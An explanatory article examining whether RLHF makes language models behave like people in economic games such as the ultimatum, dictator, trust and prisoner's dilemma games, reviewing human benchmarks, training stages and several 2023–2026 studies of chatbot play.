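# Does RLHF make language models behave like people in economic games?

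## The games, the human results and the training of chat models

Economic games are short decision tasks in which each player's payment depends on everyone's choices. Economists and psychologists use them to measure fairness, trust and cooperation, usually among strangers who play anonymously for small sums of real money. Researchers now give the same tasks to large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. These models often split money, bargain and cooperate in ways that look human. Some economists credit reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to shape what it writes. But the models may instead be repeating patterns in the text they learned from, which probably includes accounts of these games. Or the prompt may have steered them, or the resemblance may come from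 how experimenters collected and scored the answers.

Weighing these explanations requires knowing how people play the games and how developers train a model, from raw text to release. People's average choices vary widely, and individuals differ a good deal around each average. RLHF is only one of several training stages.

### Dividing a sum of money

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a fixed sum, the "pie". If the responder accepts, they divide the pie as proposed. Otherwise, both get nothing. The payoff-maximizing benchmark of a game is the choice that earns a self-interested player the most if the other players are also self-interested. In this game, we can find it by working backwards from the last move. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who foresees this offers the smallest positive amount possible.

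People play quite differently. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers in a meta-analysis, *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*. Proposers offered 40.4% of the pie on average, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. An equal split is the most common offer, as Araujo and Uhlig (2026) note in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie*, which has language models play the same game. Responders mainly reject low offers, and most turn down 20% of the pie or less, according to *Social preferences across different populations*.

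Those refusals make a generous offer hard to interpret. Suppose a proposer has $10 to split, and responders always accept half but refuse $2 more often than not. Offering $2 then earns the proposer less than $4 on average, while offering $5 earns $5. Against typical human responders, even a proposer who doesn't care about fairness would therefore do better with the equal split than with the low offer. So a near-equal offer does not by itself show that the player, human or machine, prefers fairness, and the benchmark is not the best reply to real people.

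In the dictator game, one player receives a sum and decides how much, if anything, to give to a second player, who cannot refuse. The benchmark is to give nothing. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) summarizes the standard figures, which come from the meta-analysis *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011). Dictators give 28.3% on average, and 36% of them give nothing. Those who give something therefore give about 44% on average, so the overall mean describes neither group well. Zhang and Ortmann re-examined Engel's meta-analysis in 2014 and found that people give less when the rules also let the dictator take money from the recipient.

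Over the range of stakes that laboratories can usually afford, the share people offer in ultimatum games hardly shrinks as the sum grows. Larney and colleagues pooled 31 studies, with 3,233 participants, in which experimenters had varied the stake. They measured the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in units of the standard deviation. It was 0.02 for ultimatum offers, which is practically nothing, and 0.14 for dictator gifts, which is small. Oosterbeek and colleagues did find lower percentage offers for larger pies, but the predicted drop from the smallest pie in their data to the largest was less than six percentage points. One exception is an experiment in north-east India, where stakes ran from 20 to 20,000 rupees (about $410) and proposers offered clearly smaller shares when the stake was high.

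They vary more with who is playing. Oosterbeek and colleagues cite Joseph Henrich's finding that men of the Machiguenga, a people of the Peruvian Amazon, offered 26% on average, and a Japanese study in which the average was 51%. Both samples were tiny (21 and 11 participants) and the stakes differed, so the exact gap deserves little weight. But Henrich and colleagues later compared 15 societies and again found substantial differences. Larney and colleagues point out that none of the societies studied fits the benchmark of near-zero offers. In their meta-analysis, Oosterbeek and colleagues found regional differences in what responders would accept but not in what proposers offered. However, their data come largely from similar participants, with 28 of the 75 results from the United States and 64% from groups made up mainly of economics or business students.

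For these reasons, "the human norm" is better treated as a human range, the span of average choices found in experiments with people. The middle of that range depends partly on whom the experimenters recruited.

### Trust and cooperation

In the trust game, a sender receives a sum, typically $10, and may pass any part of it to a receiver. The experimenter triples whatever the sender passes, and the receiver then decides how much to send back. A self-interested receiver returns nothing, and a sender who expects this sends nothing, although both could end up richer if the sender passed everything and the receiver shared the proceeds.

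In *Cultures of Kindness*, Johnson and Mislin collected 84 replications of this game from 29 countries. Senders passed 51% of their money on average, and receivers returned 37% of what they could return. When the transfer is tripled, that is about $1.10 back for each dollar sent, so senders roughly broke even. The average share sent ranged from 9% to 89% across studies, and Johnson and Mislin traced about 40% of the variance in sending to differences in experimental procedure, such as whether the experimenter paid every participant or only a random selection. Their later paper, *Trust games* (2011), expanded the collection to 162 replications with more than 23,000 people and also found that random payment affected the amount sent.

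More recent samples fit this picture but don't narrow the range much. In *The determinants of trust*, Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) ran the game with 7,236 people in six rich countries, in samples representative of the general population, and senders passed 60%. Senders passed only 29% and 38% in the two mobile-device experiments described in *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*. It is thus very easy for a language model to fall within the human range, since it can send anything from a third to two thirds of its money.

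In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A player earns T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector, where T > R > P > S. Defection earns more whatever the other player does, so the benchmark for a single round is to defect. When the number of rounds is known in advance, the benchmark is to defect in every round, because both players defect in the last round, which leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

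Repetition without a known end changes the benchmark. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ, and that each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Continued cooperation is worth R/(1 − δ) in expectation. A player who defects now gets T once and P from then on, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is the better choice when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

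With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the game continues with a probability of at least one half. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium above that threshold, and the theory does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

The experimental results partly follow the threshold. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) combined the field's experimental data and found that cooperation is more likely when it can be an equilibrium. But rates are high only when cooperating remains attractive to a player who is quite unsure what the other will do. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, also by Dal Bó and Fréchette, found that when no equilibrium supports cooperation, it falls to low levels as players gain experience. There is therefore no single human cooperation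 rate to compare a model with, and a comparison has to state the payoffs, the continuation probability, and how much experience the human players had.

The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. In the version used by Kovacs and colleagues, four players each receive 10 units and choose how much to put into a common project. The experimenter multiplies the total by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, so each unit contributed returns 0.4 to the contributor and 1.6 to the group. The benchmark is to contribute nothing, which leaves each player with 10 units. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 16. People typically contribute well above zero but well short of the full amount. They contribute more when the private return on each unit is higher and when they can talk to each other, and less when they have played before.

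### How developers turn text into a chat assistant

Training starts with pretraining on a very large body of text. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that this text usually comes mainly from web pages, followed by computer code, books, academic papers and encyclopedias. One openly documented collection, Dolma, holds three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 85.3% of them from a public archive of the web. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model to make the token that did come next more probable. Pretraining uses no other signal, such as human labels for whether a passage is true, kind or wise.

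The result is a base model, which continues text. If the text is the record of an ultimatum experiment, a plausible continuation may be a fair offer, a greedy one, or commentary on both. Much of the model's training text is descriptive (about how people act), but a good deal is normative (about how they should act, judged by either approval or rationality). Game theory textbooks and advice columns are both normative, but they recommend different offers.

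Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Like pretraining, SFT raises the probability of the next token, but the tokens now come from answers that someone wrote or selected as good. The examples follow a fixed layout, the chat template, which uses marker tokens to divide a conversation into system, user and assistant turns. From this stage on, the model responds in the role of the assistant, and a question such as "How much do you offer?" is addressed to that assistant.

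Preference training uses a different signal, which is people's approval of answers. In RLHF, people compare two or more answers to the same prompt and indicate which they prefer. The developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices so that it scores the kind of answer people favoured more highly. They then train the chat model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same aim but trains the chat model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. With either method, a rater who prefers "I would offer half, since that is fair" to "I would offer one cent" is approving a piece of writing, not playing the game, and might well keep more of the money if it were real.

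Many recent models also go through reasoning training, which is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, typically mathematics and programming. An automatic check rewards correct results, without using human preferences. If this training affects play in economic games, it would presumably push models towards calculation and hence towards the benchmark. That is a guess about how training on some tasks carries over to others, as is any claim about the effect of RLHF, because none of these training stages needs to include economic games to change how a model plays them.

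An aligned model is one that has been through SFT and usually preference training, so the term does not specify which stage produced a given behaviour. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide for themselves what to reveal about their training data, as Barolo explains, and many developers who publish a model's weights (its learned parameters) still keep the data private. Outsiders can compare a base model with its aligned version only if the developer releases both. To separate the effects of SFT and RLHF, they also need the versions in between, which a few fully open projects such as OLMo 2 provide. An experiment on a finished commercial chatbot measures the combined effect of all the training stages and the prompt.

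### Four tests of resemblance

"The model behaves like a person" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them can leave the other three open.

The weakest claim of resemblance is that the model's average choice lies in the human range. A program that plays the trust game by sending a random whole number of dollars from 0 to 10 sends $5 on average, or 50% of its endowment, which is almost exactly the figure in Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis. Its average would look plausible in the ultimatum game too, but nobody would say that the program trusts anyone or cares about fairness. An average in the human range is therefore only weak evidence that a model behaves like people, although an average outside that range is good evidence that it doesn't.

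A stricter test compares the whole distribution of choices. A model that gives exactly 28% in every dictator game matches the human average but resembles hardly anybody, since over a third of people give nothing and the others give much more than 28% on average. An average can also hide conflicting behaviour within one model. One model in Araujo and Uhlig's data gives nearly everything away in one role and little in another. This test needs more than published averages, but most papers omit the spread, which Oosterbeek and colleagues regret because they consider averages "a crude summary of ultimatum game data". The spread also means different things for people and models. Among people it comes mostly from differences between individuals, while across fifty runs of one model on one prompt it shows how much chance affects that model's answers. A model whose answers never vary might therefore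 still be a good imitation of one particular person, even though its distribution doesn't match the human one.

Human choices also respond more to some changes in the situation than to others. People give less when the other player cannot refuse, with the average falling from about 40% in the ultimatum game to 28% in the dictator game. Their ultimatum offers barely change when the stake rises. *Trust learning in the repeated Trust Game*, a meta-analysis of 68 studies with over 8,000 participants, found that the partner's rate of reciprocation was by far the strongest influence on how trust develops. A model could match the human distribution of ultimatum offers perfectly and still make the same offers as a dictator, or keep trusting a partner who never returns anything. It could also adjust in the human direction but start from a level at which no human group starts. Matching the human distribution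 in one version of a game is therefore weak evidence that a model will match it in another, especially since its training text may well have included the standard version.

The fourth sense concerns prediction, the probability a model assigns to a person's choice, rather than play, the choice it makes as a player. Researchers can study play by asking the model for its offer. To study prediction, they describe a person's situation, and perhaps that person's earlier moves, and compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible next moves with the move the person made. Suppose a model always gives half as a dictator. Taken as a forecast, that behaviour would assign no probability to the 36% of people who keep everything. Yet the same model, asked to forecast, might put the chance of a zero gift at exactly 36%, just as a generous person can know that many strangers are not generous.

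A model whose choices matched the human distribution in every game could still be unable to predict what a particular person will do. Knowing only how often people make each choice can be enough to predict a group's behavior accurately while predicting individuals poorly. The human data suggest that individual choices are hard to predict. Of all the traits and attitudes that Kovacs and colleagues measured, giving in the dictator game best predicted how much a person sent in the trust game, but it accounted for only 13% of the variation.

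RLHF relies on human ratings, which reward answers that people like to receive. An accurate prediction that a stranger will act selfishly is not necessarily such an answer. RLHF could therefore bring a model's play closer to the human average while making its predictions of people worse. An experiment that measures only play or only predictions would miss this.

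## The claim from ultimatum-game tests of chatbots

The boldest case for RLHF comes from a working paper about a single game, the ultimatum game. In *Is AI Becoming More Human*, Gu (2026) tested five consumer chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. Each played both proposer and responder, for itself or on behalf of a person, against either a person or another AI. The stakes ran from $10 to $10,000. Gu measured only how the chatbots played, so the results don't show how well they predict people.

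According to the paper's abstract, all five chatbots offered 30% to 47% of the pie. Their offers were 4 to 25 percentage points higher when the responder was a person than when it was an AI. The smallest share they would accept was 11 to 26 points higher when they acted for a person than for themselves, and it fell as the stake rose. The effect of the stake on offers differed between chatbots. All five gave up 25% to 63% of the money they could have earned. With four stakes, four pairings and ten repetitions of each combination, five chatbots would produce 800 observations per role. Gu reports 6,832 for proposers and 8,532 for responders, and the abstract does not explain the difference.

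Gu suggests that alignment training has compressed the models' behaviour towards human norms, because their offers lie in the human range and lack the extremes found in earlier tests. Gu also argues that successive rounds of RLHF cause identity internalization, in which models behave "as if they are human", and not merely as if they prefer the outcomes that people prefer. Either conclusion could be true without the other. A model might make offers in the human range because it has a good idea of what people accept, without treating itself as a person. A model that did treat itself as a person might still make unusually greedy offers.

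The range of 30% to 47% must describe each chatbot's average offer across the different pairings, because at least one chatbot's offers varied by 25 points depending on the responder, more than the 17 points between the highest and lowest averages. The chatbots therefore resemble people only in the weak sense that their average offers fall within the human range.

### The six earlier models

The extremes come from Araujo and Uhlig, whose experiment Gu replicated and extended. Araujo and Uhlig tested six models, five of them on an ordinary notebook computer: Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and a 32B DeepSeek model (B means billion parameters). They accessed the sixth, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, over the internet.

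Their prompts were short and gave the models no personality to imitate. When a model played for itself, the prompt said it had, for example, $10 to split with a person or another AI model, explained what would happen if the other side declined, and asked, "How much do you propose and why?" When the model advised a person, the user described the same situation and asked, "How much should I propose and why?" The responder prompts asked for the lowest share worth accepting. The opponents and the money were hypothetical.

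Araujo and Uhlig began with 100 fresh runs for each combination of model, stake and pairing, but settled on 50 because the answers varied so little. For most models, however, they analyse more than the 800 offers that 50 runs would give. They discarded answers that were incomplete or did not add up to the stake.

The table shows their averages as percentages of the pie. The changes are in percentage points and come from regressions that hold the stake and the other player's identity constant. An asterisk marks a change that is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

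| Model | Average offer | Change when the responder is a person | Change when the model advises a person | Lowest acceptable share | Change when the model acts for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | +6.8 | −10.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | −23.6 | −1.1* | 11.8 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek 32B | 33.1 | +27.2 | −12.8 | 16.5 | −11.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | −1.8* | −71.6 | 10.0 | −9.8 |
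| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | +6.6 | +0.9* | 46.7 | −3.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | +12.9 | −5.3 | 36.3 | +29.6 |

Araujo and Uhlig sort this behaviour into three modes. In "Spock mode", named after the logical character in *Star Trek*, a model stays close to the payoff-maximizing benchmark. In "human mode", it makes fair offers and refuses low ones. They had reason to expect the first from game theory and the second because the models were trained on text that people wrote. They also found a more surprising "altruistic mode", in which the proposer gives away considerably more than half. People rarely do this, and a self-interested player never would. The same model can switch modes when the stake or the pairing changes.

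Stakes affected most of the models more than they usually affect people. For every tenfold increase in the amount to be split, the share that Llama 3.2 3B offered fell by 13 percentage points, or about 40 points between $10 and $10,000. The DeepSeek model, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B also offered smaller shares as the amount grew, while GPT-5 mini's offers hardly changed and Gemma's rose. However, few experiments with people cover a thousandfold range of stakes, and in the one in north-east India that did, people also offered clearly smaller shares at the highest stakes.

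Most of the models' offers also varied far less than people's do in the same situation. For four of the six models, the stake and the pairing together explained 84% to 94% of the variation in offers. Mistral and GPT-5 mini were less predictable.

### What a forgone payoff measures

Both papers report that the models left money on the table, and both take this as evidence that the models do not maximize payoffs. Araujo and Uhlig's calculation starts from the smallest share that the responder would accept. For a human responder they assumed 25% of the pie. For an AI they used the average minimum that the same model had stated as a responder in that situation. The best a proposer can do is to offer exactly this minimum. Call it *m* and the actual offer *x*, both as shares of the pie. The proposer then forgoes

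(*x* − *m*)/(1 − *m*)

of the feasible payoff if *x* is at least *m*, and all of it if *x* is lower, because the responder refuses.

By this formula, a proposer who offers half the pie to a person, the most common human offer, forgoes a third of the feasible payoff. One who makes the average human offer of 40.4% forgoes about 21%. If Gu used the same calculation, the chatbot at the low end of the 25% to 63% range did little worse than an ordinary human proposer. The assumption about *m* also matters a lot. Real responders don't share a known cut-off of 25%, and a proposer who is unsure of the cut-off has a selfish reason to offer more.

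The measure also doesn't distinguish offering too much from offering too little. When Llama 3.3 70B played for itself against another AI, it forwent 96% of the feasible payoff because it gave almost everything away. GPT-5 mini also forwent 96% when it advised a person who faced an AI, but its offers were tiny. They evidently fell just short of the minimum GPT-5 mini had stated as a responder, so the calculation counted nearly all of them as refused. A large forgone payoff therefore doesn't show that a model is generous, or that RLHF made it generous.

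### A human average without human offers

Of the six models, Llama 3.3 70B's average offer is closest to the human average, at 44% compared with about 40%. Based on that figure alone, it would be the best example of human mode.

But the 44% combines two different kinds of answer. In Araujo and Uhlig's regression, the model's offer is about 92% of a $10 stake when it plays for itself against another AI, and about 20% when it advises a person who faces an AI. These are fitted values, not raw averages, and the regression assumes that the effects of stake and pairing add together. In a fuller regression that lets these effects interact, the figures are 92% and 7%.

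The spread of the offers confirms this. The standard error that Araujo and Uhlig report for the 44% average implies a standard deviation of about 45 percentage points across 1,500 offers. With that average, the largest possible standard deviation is just under 50 points, which would occur only if every offer were 0% or 100%. No more than about a fifth of the offers can therefore have been near 44%. The average resembles a human one because the experiment happened to include about as many prompts in which the model played for itself as prompts in which it gave advice. A different mix could have produced an average near 90% or near 10% from the same model.

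The model's weights were the same for both prompts, so the change in wording moved the offer from 92% to 20%. Training must have shaped how the model reacts to that wording, but RLHF alone cannot explain the difference between the two offers.

### RLHF as the cause of generosity

Araujo and Uhlig suggest that RLHF causes the altruistic mode, but their confidence varies. They write in one place that RLHF "may over-correct for politeness in some cases" and in another that the generous offers are "likely" due to it. The University of Chicago's February 2026 research brief on the paper uses the stronger wording. The explanation is plausible enough, since raters who reward helpful, polite answers could teach a model to be accommodating, and an accommodating model might give away too much when bargaining.

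In the revised abstract of their paper, Araujo and Uhlig now give a different explanation, that the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk". This fits the reasons the models gave for their offers. On this account, the model offers a lot so that the responder won't refuse, which is a selfish motive and need not involve politeness. But Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI about 92% of $10, while as a responder in the same pairing it would have accepted about 19%. Either the model badly misjudges the risk of refusal, or that risk doesn't explain its offer.

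A dictator game could help decide between these explanations. The recipient cannot refuse, so offers should fall if they come from fear of refusal but not if they come from a disposition to give. Araujo and Uhlig ran only the ultimatum game, but Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, ran both games with ten leading models. Only five of the ten offered more in the ultimatum game. For the other five, the risk of refusal does not seem to raise offers. Those models may be disposed to give, or they may produce a standard answer whatever the rules. Neither possibility points specifically to RLHF, since a model could pick up a standard answer from pretraining text or SFT examples.

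### Whether alignment training compressed the offers

Showing that training compressed behaviour requires observing the behaviour before and after the training. Gu's "before" group consists of the models that Araujo and Uhlig tested, which the abstract describes as "research-grade", but those models had also been through post-training. Araujo and Uhlig classify all of them except the DeepSeek model as "instruct" models, the usual label for versions trained to follow instructions. The DeepSeek model is "distilled", meaning that its developer trained it to imitate a larger model's answers. Testing the claim would require comparing base models with their aligned versions, and neither study includes a base model.

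The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to the amount of alignment training. Only OpenAI and Google appear in both groups, and with different products. GPT-5 mini averaged 7.5% and ChatGPT somewhere between 30% and 47%, but GPT-5 mini is a small model that was accessed directly, not an earlier version of the ChatGPT that Gu tested. A consumer chatbot usually comes with hidden instructions from its developer, which could change how it answers a question about money without any change in training.

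Model size could also explain the difference. The only two models that gave away more than half on average, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, were also the smallest of those whose size is public. Without them, the highest average in Araujo and Uhlig's data is 44%, which is within Gu's range. The consumer chatbots are probably much larger than either. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that answers in tasks about preferences become more human-like as models get larger or more advanced. Larger models might therefore stop giving away more than half even without extra alignment training. This doesn't rule out Gu's explanation, because more advanced models have often had more post-training too. Size also doesn't explain all of the data, since Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the open models, made the most lopsided offers of all when it played for itself.

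If alignment training had pulled leading models towards the human average, other tests from the same period should show it. Polachek and colleagues, who published in April 2026, two months before Gu, found substantial variation across ten models, four of which were consistently more generous than people. Their tests used high stakes and included the dictator game, so the results are not directly comparable with Gu's, but they make it less likely that Gu's narrow range holds for current models in general. Gu's sample of five chatbots from four companies is also small, and adding one more model like GPT-5 mini would have more than doubled the range.

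Another difficulty is that Araujo and Uhlig use RLHF to explain why some models give away more than half, while Gu uses it to explain why none do. Both explanations could be right if early preference training pushes offers too high and later rounds correct the excess. If this reasonable hypothesis is true, offers within one family of models should rise above half after the first round of preference training and then come back down. Neither study tests this. Without such a prediction, RLHF can explain an average offer of 68% as easily as one of 40%, and no result would count against it. GPT-5 mini, a post-trained model that offered less than a tenth of the pie, fits neither explanation.

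### Whether the chatbots act as if they were human

Gu found that the chatbots treated human and AI opponents differently even when they played for themselves. Gu therefore rejects the simpler explanation that a chatbot just serves whomever it works for, since the mention of a human should then matter only when the chatbot has a human client. Gu concludes that the chatbots have taken on a human identity, which the paper calls identity internalization, and attributes this to repeated RLHF.

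The objection to the simpler explanation is a good one, but a chatbot can treat people differently from machines for reasons unrelated to its own identity. For example, people refuse low offers, so even a selfish proposer has a reason to offer them more. Araujo and Uhlig assume that people refuse anything below 25%, while the lowest offers that four of their six models would accept average between 0.2% and 16.5%, depending on the model. A selfish proposer who knew these figures would offer a person about 9 to 25 percentage points more than it would offer one of those models. Gu found a difference of 4 to 25 points. The close match is partly luck, since Gu tested other chatbots, but it shows that the effect is not too large for a strategic explanation.

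Language models had some knowledge of how people play the ultimatum game well before the current chatbots existed. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) gave each model the names of a proposer and a responder and an offer between $0 and $10, and had it simulate the responder's decision. The smaller models accepted fair and unfair offers equally often, but the larger ones did not. The ability to simulate how people reject unfair offers thus seems to depend at least partly on model size, and a model could acquire it from pretraining text. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that the higher offers that four of their models made to people may reflect "received wisdom from human experiments".

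Gu could also be right that RLHF produces the effect but wrong that it does so by giving a model a human identity. Raters may prefer answers that show consideration for people. An assistant trained on such ratings would have learned to favour a person over a program, which is how one might want a machine to behave.

It is also unclear whether people would behave this way. In *Ultimatum bargaining*, Ozkes and Hanaki (2024) found in an experiment that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person. The second result gives Gu some support, because an AI that plays for itself has no human beneficiary, and a human-like player might well be less generous to it. On the whole, though, a marked difference between offers to people and offers to machines is doubtful evidence of a human identity.

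The responder results are harder to reconcile with Gu's hypothesis. A model that behaved as if it were a person would presumably demand as much for itself as for a person, but Gu's chatbots accepted shares 11 to 26 points smaller when they acted for themselves than when they acted for a person. Gu might answer that any mention of a human brings out human norms, whichever side the human is on. That is possible, but a model could react this way to a word in the prompt without behaving as if it were human itself.

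The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference. In Araujo and Uhlig's prompts, a model that plays for itself states the lowest share it "would accept", while a model that acts for a person states the lowest share that person "should accept". The first wording calls for a description of behaviour and the second for advice, and advice on whether to accept a low offer is likely to draw on norms of fairness. If Gu kept these prompts, as one would expect in a replication, the results cannot separate the effect of acting for a person from the effect of being asked what someone *should* do. People's expectations may also matter. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), a study of 2,658 people, found that they apply different norms when a language model splits money on someone's behalf. A chatbot that had learned those norms would also change its answers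 with its role.

The pattern that Gu describes is largely absent from the earlier data. When Araujo and Uhlig's models acted for a person, the lowest share they would accept fell for five of the six models and rose only for Llama 3.2 3B, by 30 points. Four of the six made higher offers to people than to AIs, but Gemma's offers to people were 24 points lower. In the fullest regression, Gemma advises a person facing another person to offer between nothing and 7%, which most people would refuse.

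Gu can reply that the pattern appears only after further rounds of RLHF. Strikingly, all five chatbots moved in the same direction in both roles, unlike the earlier models. But to attribute this to additional RLHF, researchers would have to give the same prompts to successive versions of the same model and know what training changed between them.

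## Surveys across many models and successive versions

Gu suggests that alignment training moves models' behaviour towards human norms. If so, current models should play similarly, and each new version should play more like people than the last. Researchers can test these predictions by giving the same games to many models or to successive versions from one developer. The results mostly go against both predictions, although early tests of ChatGPT seemed to support them.

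### The behavioural Turing test

The best-known early test is *A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023), though later versions have since replaced all the models in it. Mei and colleagues gave versions of ChatGPT a personality survey and games that measure trust, fairness, altruism, cooperation and attitudes to risk, then compared the answers with those of 108,314 people from more than 50 countries. GPT-4 was statistically indistinguishable from a randomly chosen person. The older GPT-3 was detectably non-human, as the Santa Fe Institute reported when the paper appeared in a journal in February 2024. Where GPT-4 differed from typical people, it was usually more altruistic and cooperative. Mei and colleagues estimated that it played as if it were maximizing the average of its own payoff and its partner's.

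"Indistinguishable" has a narrow meaning here. The test draws one answer from the model and one from the human data, and checks which of the two is more common among people. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, write the model's success rate as

W = Pr(p(a) > p(h)),

where *a* is the model's answer, *h* is the person's answer, and p(x) is the share of people who give answer x. One random person compared with another cannot win more than half the time, since each is equally likely to have given the more common answer. A model can do better. About 36% of people give nothing in the dictator game. If that is the most common gift, a program that always gives nothing wins 64% of the comparisons and never loses, although it is completely selfish and never varies. The test rewards a model for finding the most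 common human answer and doesn't penalize it for never giving any other. Indeed, a University of Michigan interview about the study describes ChatGPT's preferences as "much narrower than the human distribution".

Models from later in 2026 still have this limitation. Saxena and colleagues ran five of the same games on eight language models, including Google's Gemini Argon, and on ten "decision models", which developers fine-tune to assign a probability to each option on a list. The language models were better at matching the most common human answer, but the four leading decision models came significantly closer to the full human distribution in 79 of 80 comparisons. The two kinds of model differ in how they answer as well as in their training, so the comparison doesn't show that alignment training narrowed the language models' choices.

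There are signs of improvement outside games. Saxena and colleagues had the models answer a survey about household spending as 1,000 different people. Only two language models, one of them Gemini Argon, fitted the human answers better than an even spread across the options.

### GPT-4 in repeated games

GPT-4 looked far less cooperative when it played the same partner repeatedly. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested it alongside two older OpenAI models, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. In each round of their ten-round prisoner's dilemma, both players got 8 points if they both cooperated and 5 if they both defected. If only one defected, that player got 10 and the other got 0. GPT-4 cooperated at first, but if its partner defected once, it never cooperated again, even when the partner cooperated in every later round.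 This result largely held when Akata and colleagues changed the labels, the order of the options, the currency and the cover story. GPT-4 became more forgiving when they told it that the other player could make mistakes.

When the number of rounds is known, constant defection is the payoff-maximizing benchmark, so GPT-4 did not play badly, but it played differently from what Mei and colleagues' estimate implies. A player who maximizes the average of the two players' payoffs would cooperate with a cooperator, because that average is 8 if it cooperates and 5 if it defects. Yet GPT-4 defected in every round even when Akata and colleagues told it that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate. A model can therefore look altruistic in one set of games and selfish in another, so a survey's conclusion depends partly on which games it includes.

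The other game that Akata and colleagues examined closely, the Battle of the Sexes, rewards two players for choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one. People often take turns, but when GPT-4 played a program that alternated between the options, it kept choosing its own favourite, so the two matched only half the time. It did this even though it could predict the program's next move correctly from the fifth round onwards, or from the third when it was only observing.

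When prompted to make a prediction before each choice, GPT-4 began to take turns as well. Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play against GPT-4, some with this prompt and some without it. People coordinated better with the prompted version and were more likely to think it was human, although its training had not changed.

### Agreement and disagreement among newer models

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models included Claude models up to Opus 4.6, OpenAI models from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.4, and Gemini models from 2.0 Flash to 3.1 Pro. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompts stated the number of rounds.

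The models played most alike in games of competition and coordination, where they came close to game theory's benchmarks. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, which the models roughly did. In the beauty contest, each player tries to guess a fraction, such as two thirds, of the average guess. The benchmark is zero, because everyone should keep undercutting everyone else. People typically start at about 37, while the models reasoned through several rounds of undercutting. Compression would also make models agree, but around human norms rather than the textbook answers seen here, which many people don't give.

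Cooperation varied much more, from 1.5% of choices for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso cites human averages of 37% cooperation in a single-round prisoner's dilemma and contributions of about 38% in public goods games. These averages are near the middle of the models' range, but the range is so wide that few models are close to them. The single-round figure is also only a rough comparison for ten-round games.

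The two extremes are not strictly comparable either, because the models faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly smaller models, including GPT-5 Nano, played each other as well as fixed programs. The nine frontier models, including Opus 4.6, played only the programs, once for each combination of game and program. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% after its partner had defected, so its overall rate depends heavily on which programs it met. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2% of the time even after its partner had cooperated, so the two models would still differ greatly against any partner that often cooperated. Llama 3.3 70B, which made lopsided offers in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, cooperated more often after a defection (22%) than after cooperation (14%).

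People usually cooperate less as the known end of a game approaches, and by the final round only 10% to 20% still cooperate. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated about 57% of the time in round ten, the final round. Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 54% until round nine and then dropped to zero. People fall between these two patterns, and an average over all ten rounds would not show this difference.

Offers in bargaining also vary widely between models. Polachek and colleagues tested ten models with the instructions from the high-stakes experiment in north-east India, which explain that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, so the proposer should offer the minimum. The original experimenters wanted to elicit low offers, and people who read these instructions offered 19% on average. The models' average offers ranged from 2% to 45%, a far wider range than Gu's 30% to 47%. GPT-5.1, Gemini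 2.5 Pro, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo offered clearly more than people. GPT-4 and Opus 4.1 were close to the human average, while Kimi K1.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro offered 6% or less.

GPT-5.1 offered 45%, more than twice as much as people who read the same instructions, though close to the usual human average of about 40%. Some of the difference may be because those people were Indian villagers playing for large sums. Still, GPT-5.1 seems to have made a standard fair offer and largely ignored the argument for a low one.

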